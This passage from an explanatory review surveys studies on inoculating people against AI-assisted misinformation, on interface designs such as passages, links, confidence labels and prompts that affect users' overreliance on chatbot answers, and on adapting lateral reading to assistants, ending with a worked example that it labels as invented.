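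Only 67% of people assigned to the prebunking chatbot sent at least three messages. If the conversation had no effect on the others, its effect on those who took part would be about 0.27/0.67, or 0.40 points, which is still below the estimate for the article. A short article may therefore be the better choice for a specific rumour, since it also costs less and takes less effort from the reader.

### Warning people about AI itself

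Inoculation could also prepare people for misleading arguments from an assistant. A warning alone seems to do little. In *Just the Facts*, the model was about as persuasive when people were told that it would try to change their minds as when they weren't. But the model was arguing against conspiracy theories, so the result doesn't show how a warning would work against falsehoods.

Emily Spearing and colleagues tested that more directly in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025). Warning people beforehand reduced their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on their reasoning. Correcting the article afterwards worked better.

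General distrust can also lead people to doubt true claims. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe an experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and a warning makes people reject ten more of its answers at random, they will on average reject nine correct answers to avoid one mistake.

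A lesson about a particular technique might be more precise. It could explain paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, and ask people to look for what an answer leaves out. But people would still need to find the missing evidence, and these experiments did not test whether such a lesson would lead them to look for it.

### Corrected claims or better evaluation?

AI-written prebunking had an effect on the topic people had not discussed, as one would expect from McGuire's work. This is the strongest sign that it taught something general. But both topics were about illegitimate votes in American elections, and a fact about how officials secure elections can be evidence against misleading claims about either. People could have applied the facts they had just read without getting better at evaluating unfamiliar claims.

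For many participants, the exercise was also closer to debunking than prebunking. Republicans rated the claims at about 7 out of 10 before the experiment, so they had probably already heard these rumours or similar ones.

The main outcomes did not include belief in true claims about problems with elections. For example, voter registers do contain some out-of-date entries. Someone who evaluates the rumour about dead voters well would accept this and still ask whether anybody had voted under those names. The experiment can't distinguish that person from one who now dismisses every report of a problem. The rise in confidence in the vote count suggests that people did not become suspicious of everything, but it would also fit a general shift towards trusting elections.

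On this evidence, AI-delivered inoculation corrects listed claims and some closely related ones, but it has not been shown to teach people to evaluate claims themselves. To show that it does, researchers would have to test people later on true and false claims about an unrelated subject and record whether they checked the sources. AI can write messages quickly, but this doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen claims, because a model can draft an issue-based message only after someone has anticipated the rumour and if reliable facts about it exist.

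## Which designs and habits make users check more?

Inoculation works only if people remember the lesson when they meet a misleading claim. Designers can instead change what people see when an assistant answers, and users can change what they ask. Either way, whether users check an answer depends largely on how much effort it takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

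### Evidence or explanation

An assistant can support its answer by showing text from its sources or explaining why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared these approaches in a study of 162 Americans. Participants checked 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

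| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Time per detail (correct judgements only) | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Usefulness of the material (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so passages saved more than a quarter of the time at no clear cost. But the similar totals hide a large difference in overreliance. Let w be the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Since about 30% of the answers were wrong, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3w − 0.3(1 − w). For the group with AI explanations,

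0.808 − 0.865 = 0.3(2w − 1),

which gives w of about 0.4. These people therefore accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives 26% for the full article and 19% for the passages.

People with passages also rejected more right answers. By the same method, they accepted only about 84% of them, compared with 91% for people with the full article and 98% for people with the explanation. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have been the most accurate, at 92%, and those with passages the least, at 84%. People with passages would have been more accurate than those with explanations only if more than about a quarter of the answers had been wrong.

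The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from explanations. The researchers told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, so participants had good reason to treat the explanation as a second opinion. The passages also helped less when an answer summarised or listed several points. Accuracy on these answers was highest with the full article, although the difference from the passages was not statistically significant. Three paragraphs may leave out some of the information needed to check such an answer.

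Many assistants provide links, which the user has to open, instead of passages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight hard questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw a reply to each question from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity in summer 2024. Each reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

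| Reply included | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Time when Theta was wrong | Rated quality of justification when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 min | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 min | 5.5 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 min | 3.9 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 min | 5.4 |

When Theta was wrong, users also answered wrongly (overreliance) 83% of the time with an explanation alone and 68% of the time with links alone. Here too, links alone gave higher overall accuracy than an explanation alone only if the assistant was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Adding links to an explanation slightly raised accuracy whether Theta was right or wrong, but users took about 20 seconds longer per question.

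Most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly only 37% of the time if they opened a link, and 24% if they had links but didn't open any. More careful people may have opened more links, so opening them may not have caused the whole difference.

Explanations and links together also made people feel they had finished. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or links, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 26% when the wrong answer came with both.

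Some explanations contradicted themselves. One response from Theta put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, and Kim and colleagues had not planted them, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

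### Evidence that people actually open

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. They could click to open two short documents beside each verdict without leaving the page. They also saw the system's percentage certainty, and some saw an explanation of either the verdict or the system's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

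In *Show me the evidence*, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a link about a quarter of the time when they had one. Convenience probably explains some of the difference, but participants in *Show me the evidence* were also specifically asked to judge the system. In an earlier small trial, the researchers had asked people whether each claim was true. Those people concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a five-minute limit per claim.

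Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Participants who were given an explanation opened fewer documents, but were not significantly more likely to use an incorrect verdict.

| Group | Opened all the evidence | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts | Helpfulness of explanation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% | 3.3 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% | 3.9 |
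| Explanation of uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% | 3.8 |

These results suggest that explanations are less harmful when people can easily compare them with the evidence. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. It also didn't measure whether people reached the right view of the claim, because "do more research" was always an option.

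Participants most often complained that they couldn't see where the evidence came from. The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of them wouldn't affect the results. Without the names, participants had to read vertically, which means judging a text by its own content instead of looking up its source. Some tried to guess the source from the style of the text, and some trusted evidence more because it contained statistics.

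Showing a passage next to an answer makes it easy to see whether the assistant reported the text correctly. But readers can't tell from the passage whether its author is competent, who paid for the work, or whether the text was copied from another page. A better display for contested claims would also show the publisher, the date and the original source.

### Signals of doubt

Designers can also show how confident an assistant is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such signals on 5,151 American AI users. In June 2025, each participant looked at a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no signal, while others had a label of high or low confidence, a more prominent version of the label, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with wording that expressed confidence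 or doubt.

Participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.8 and 3.6 out of 5. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Answers with signals of high confidence were rated about 0.15 points higher than those with signals of low confidence, and being correct raised ratings by roughly the same amount. The type of signal made little difference, and any effect it had on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

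That disappearance is weaker evidence against confidence labels than it seems, because a label can't help someone who already knows the answer. The researchers also assigned high and low confidence labels to answers regardless of whether they were right, so the labels couldn't help people judge them. The experiment therefore tested whether people believe labels, not whether accurate labels help. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's actual confidence.

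An accurate confidence label can still mislead people who misunderstand it. In interviews with eight users, some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the answer was an 85% match to its source. One person thought high confidence meant the assistant had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

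Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, percentages produced slightly less initial trust than labels. Neither result shows which version would make people check more, because the experiment did not record checking or the time it took. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, about 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least sometimes, but only 14 said they always did.

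### Questions and pauses

Another approach is to interrupt people and make them think. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, asked 40 students to research how AI is affecting education, using Perplexity for up to 25 minutes. Half saw prompts beside their notes, with questions such as what perspectives they might be missing or whether they had understood an answer. A researcher watching over Zoom sent the prompts, though they seemed automatic.

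| Measure | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Topics explored | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Queries | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Sources opened | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Students who pursued an idea with follow-up questions | 80% | 50% |
| Search time | 18.2 min | 16.3 min |

The increase in topics was the clearest result. The differences in queries, sources and time could be due to chance. The increase in follow-up questions only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and a standard correction for small groups would raise the p-value to about 0.10. Students looked more widely, but the study did not measure accuracy or overreliance, so it cannot show whether their judgement improved.

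Students found the prompt about missing perspectives the most helpful. It led some to notice that they had read only about AI's benefits. Others ignored prompts that arrived while they were writing, and one student who was asked to summarise what they had learned got Perplexity to do it. Prompts are easy for designers to add, but they work only if people are willing to do the thinking themselves.

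A stricter design, cognitive forcing, holds back the AI's recommendation, for example until the user has committed to a judgement. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, forcing has reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations have. But it describes an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. Users who know nothing about a claim may also be able to commit only to a guess.

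The assistant can also ask questions before it answers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor that looks for the weak part of a user's argument and asks for evidence. For example, if a user argues that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in a scandal, the tutor asks for evidence that the friend's conduct reflects on the candidate. If the user supplies a complete argument that is still flawed, the tutor rebuts it.

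Twenty people rated the tutor above ordinary language models, but the ratings don't show whether these people became better at judging claims. Telling an assistant to teach is also not enough. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o never clearly challenged the student in 53% of simulated lessons.

Questions can do harm when the assistant hasn't identified the mistake. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes two cases among people designing a mechanical part. One designer had set up the forces on the part correctly, but changed them for the worse when the agent asked what would happen if they were wrong. The other had made a mistake, and explaining their reasoning strengthened their belief in it. The tutor for fallacies avoids this problem because it starts with an argument already known to be flawed, but nobody can tell an assistant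 in advance which side of a contested claim to question.

An experiment comparing an assistant that gives answers with one that asks questions should also record how often users check claims in every group. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant for lessons on climate change that asks students for evidence and won't make the decision for them. The researchers logged how often students checked its claims against the sources provided, but only in the group that used it, so the log can't show whether its questions led students to check more.

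### Lateral reading with an assistant

People can also check more without a better design. The Digital Inquiry Group, which grew out of the Stanford work on lateral reading, now applies the method to assistants. In its lesson *AI Chatbot Claims*, produced with the civics organisation iCivics, students investigate a chatbot's claims by reading laterally and learn how chatbots produce information. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson that also covers how to prompt an assistant for better information.

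When an AI assistant's answer cites no sources, students have to ask for some before they can check them. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a pilot study in which students judged a ChatGPT answer that cited nothing. Some praised it as detailed and complete. At the time, the Digital Inquiry Group was experimenting with teaching students to ask for sources and to direct the assistant towards experts and away from Reddit threads and random blogs.

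Caulfield has gone further and redrafted SIFT. *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* proposes that people put a claim into an assistant, ask about the evidence, ask for better sources, and then open the links to check that the assistant reported them accurately. In the original method, people were meant to investigate the source early on. Caulfield now thinks this often wastes time, because the person who shares a claim on social media is usually just passing it on. Over three days in October 2023, posts about the Hamas attack on Israel from the six most-followed news organisations on Twitter got 112 million views, while posts from seven accounts that existed only on Twitter, and mostly gave no sources, got 1.6 billion.

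For the second step, Caulfield, in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, recommends asking for the evidence for and against the claim. Caulfield's example is a post accusing a company of killing off bowling leagues. The first answer from Google's AI Mode mostly restated the accusation. After the follow-up question, AI Mode gave the other side's case, including the argument that one busy Saturday of casual bowling could earn about $60,000, compared with about $50,000 from a league over a whole season. Caulfield notes that the comparison isn't quite like for like and that many of the citations were to Reddit. Anyone who planned to repeat the figure would have to trace it to its source.

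Asking again also helps because the same question can produce different answers. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, describes another of Caulfield's examples, in which AI Mode usually recognised a misattributed photograph but occasionally accepted it as real. When asked for the evidence on both sides, it concluded that the photograph was not what people claimed.

Much of this advice has had little testing. Caulfield ran more than a thousand tests of follow-up questions and found that nearly any neutral question improved the answer, and that questions about evidence helped most. But Caulfield's own automated system graded the answers, and the tests did not measure whether readers judged claims better. Caulfield calls the new version of SIFT a draft and wishes for the resources to test it. The classroom trials in Nebraska and elsewhere support lateral reading on the open web,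 not these adaptations.

Teaching time may also matter. The best SIFT courses Caulfield has seen took about seven hours, although two 45-minute sessions have also had strong effects. A list of good prompts may achieve no more than the single search tips that Elsweiler and colleagues tested.

There is also a good objection to leaving the source until later. A science educator who commented on Caulfield's draft pointed out that scientific evidence is often too hard for students to assess, whereas checking the source gave them a place to start. Goldman's analysis supports this, since novices can understand who paid for a study more easily than they can judge an argument about its methods. Caulfield replied that people can take the later steps in any order. In one lesson, about a study of chocolate and memory, students could ask whether the chocolate industry had paid for the research. The assistant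 found the authors' statement of interests and answered no. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield also has students trace the study itself, which takes two clicks. The study's highlights mention flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate.

### Checking a claim from an unfamiliar institute

This example, including the institute and its figure, is invented. A reader sees a video that cites the Institute for Classroom Attention for the claim that banning phones in schools raises exam results by 14%. The reader has never heard of the institute and asks an assistant whether the claim is true. The assistant answers that recent research supports it and links to five pages.

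The reader already has a verdict and what look like five sources, but asks four more questions and then opens two pages.

| Step | What the assistant can do | What the user must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that banning phones raises exam results by 14%?" | Give a provisional verdict and some links | That the answer is about this claim and not a weaker one, such as that teachers like the bans |
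| "Who first made this claim, and where?" | Follow the video back through a news story to a report by the institute | That the report contains the figure, and what the figure measures |
| "Who funds the institute, according to sources other than the institute?" | Search news stories and public records, and find a company that sells lockable phone pouches | That the record is about this institute and not one with a similar name |
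| "What is the strongest evidence against the claim?" | Find a larger study that compared schools with and without bans | That the study exists, measured exam results and found what the assistant reports |
| "Which of the pages you cited did their own research?" | Group pages that share figures and quotations | That the pages really have a common origin, by comparing a few sentences and dates |
| Open the institute's report and the opposing study | Point to the relevant page or table | What each study did, and whether it supports the conclusion |

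The answer about funding gives the reader a reason for caution, but a company with something to sell can still be right. Finding no funder would not have shown that the institute was independent, because some organisations don't disclose their donors.

Asking whether the pages are independent makes more difference. Three of the five are news stories based on the institute's press release, and the other two are the report and the institute's own summary of it, so the reader has only one source. An assistant can miss this if journalists have reworded the press release, so the reader should check whether any of the stories adds its own evidence.

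The two pages to open are the one the claim depends on and the best one against it. In the institute's report, the share of pupils who passed their exams rose from 50% to 57% in 12 schools that had banned phones, which is seven percentage points, or a relative increase of 14%. The video's number is right, but the report didn't include schools without a ban, so it can't show that the ban caused the rise.

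The opposing study covers 90 schools. Pass rates rose by six points in those with bans and by five points in those without, so the bans may account for

6 − 5 = 1 percentage point.

The reader can reasonably conclude that results rose after the bans, that most of the rise would probably have happened anyway, and that the bans may have helped a little. Reaching this conclusion depended on noticing that only one of the two studies had a comparison group. The assistant's first verdict and the source of the institute's money could not have established it.

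A reader who doesn't know why a comparison group matters could ask the assistant, then look for a review by specialists with no stake in the result. If the specialists also disagree, the reader should stay unsure.

Few people will do all this for every video. Caulfield advises that readers can stop after asking about the evidence if they are only curious, but should go on if the claim has real consequences, provokes strong emotion or is something they plan to share. A parent about to vote on a school's phone policy, for example, has good reason to open both studies.
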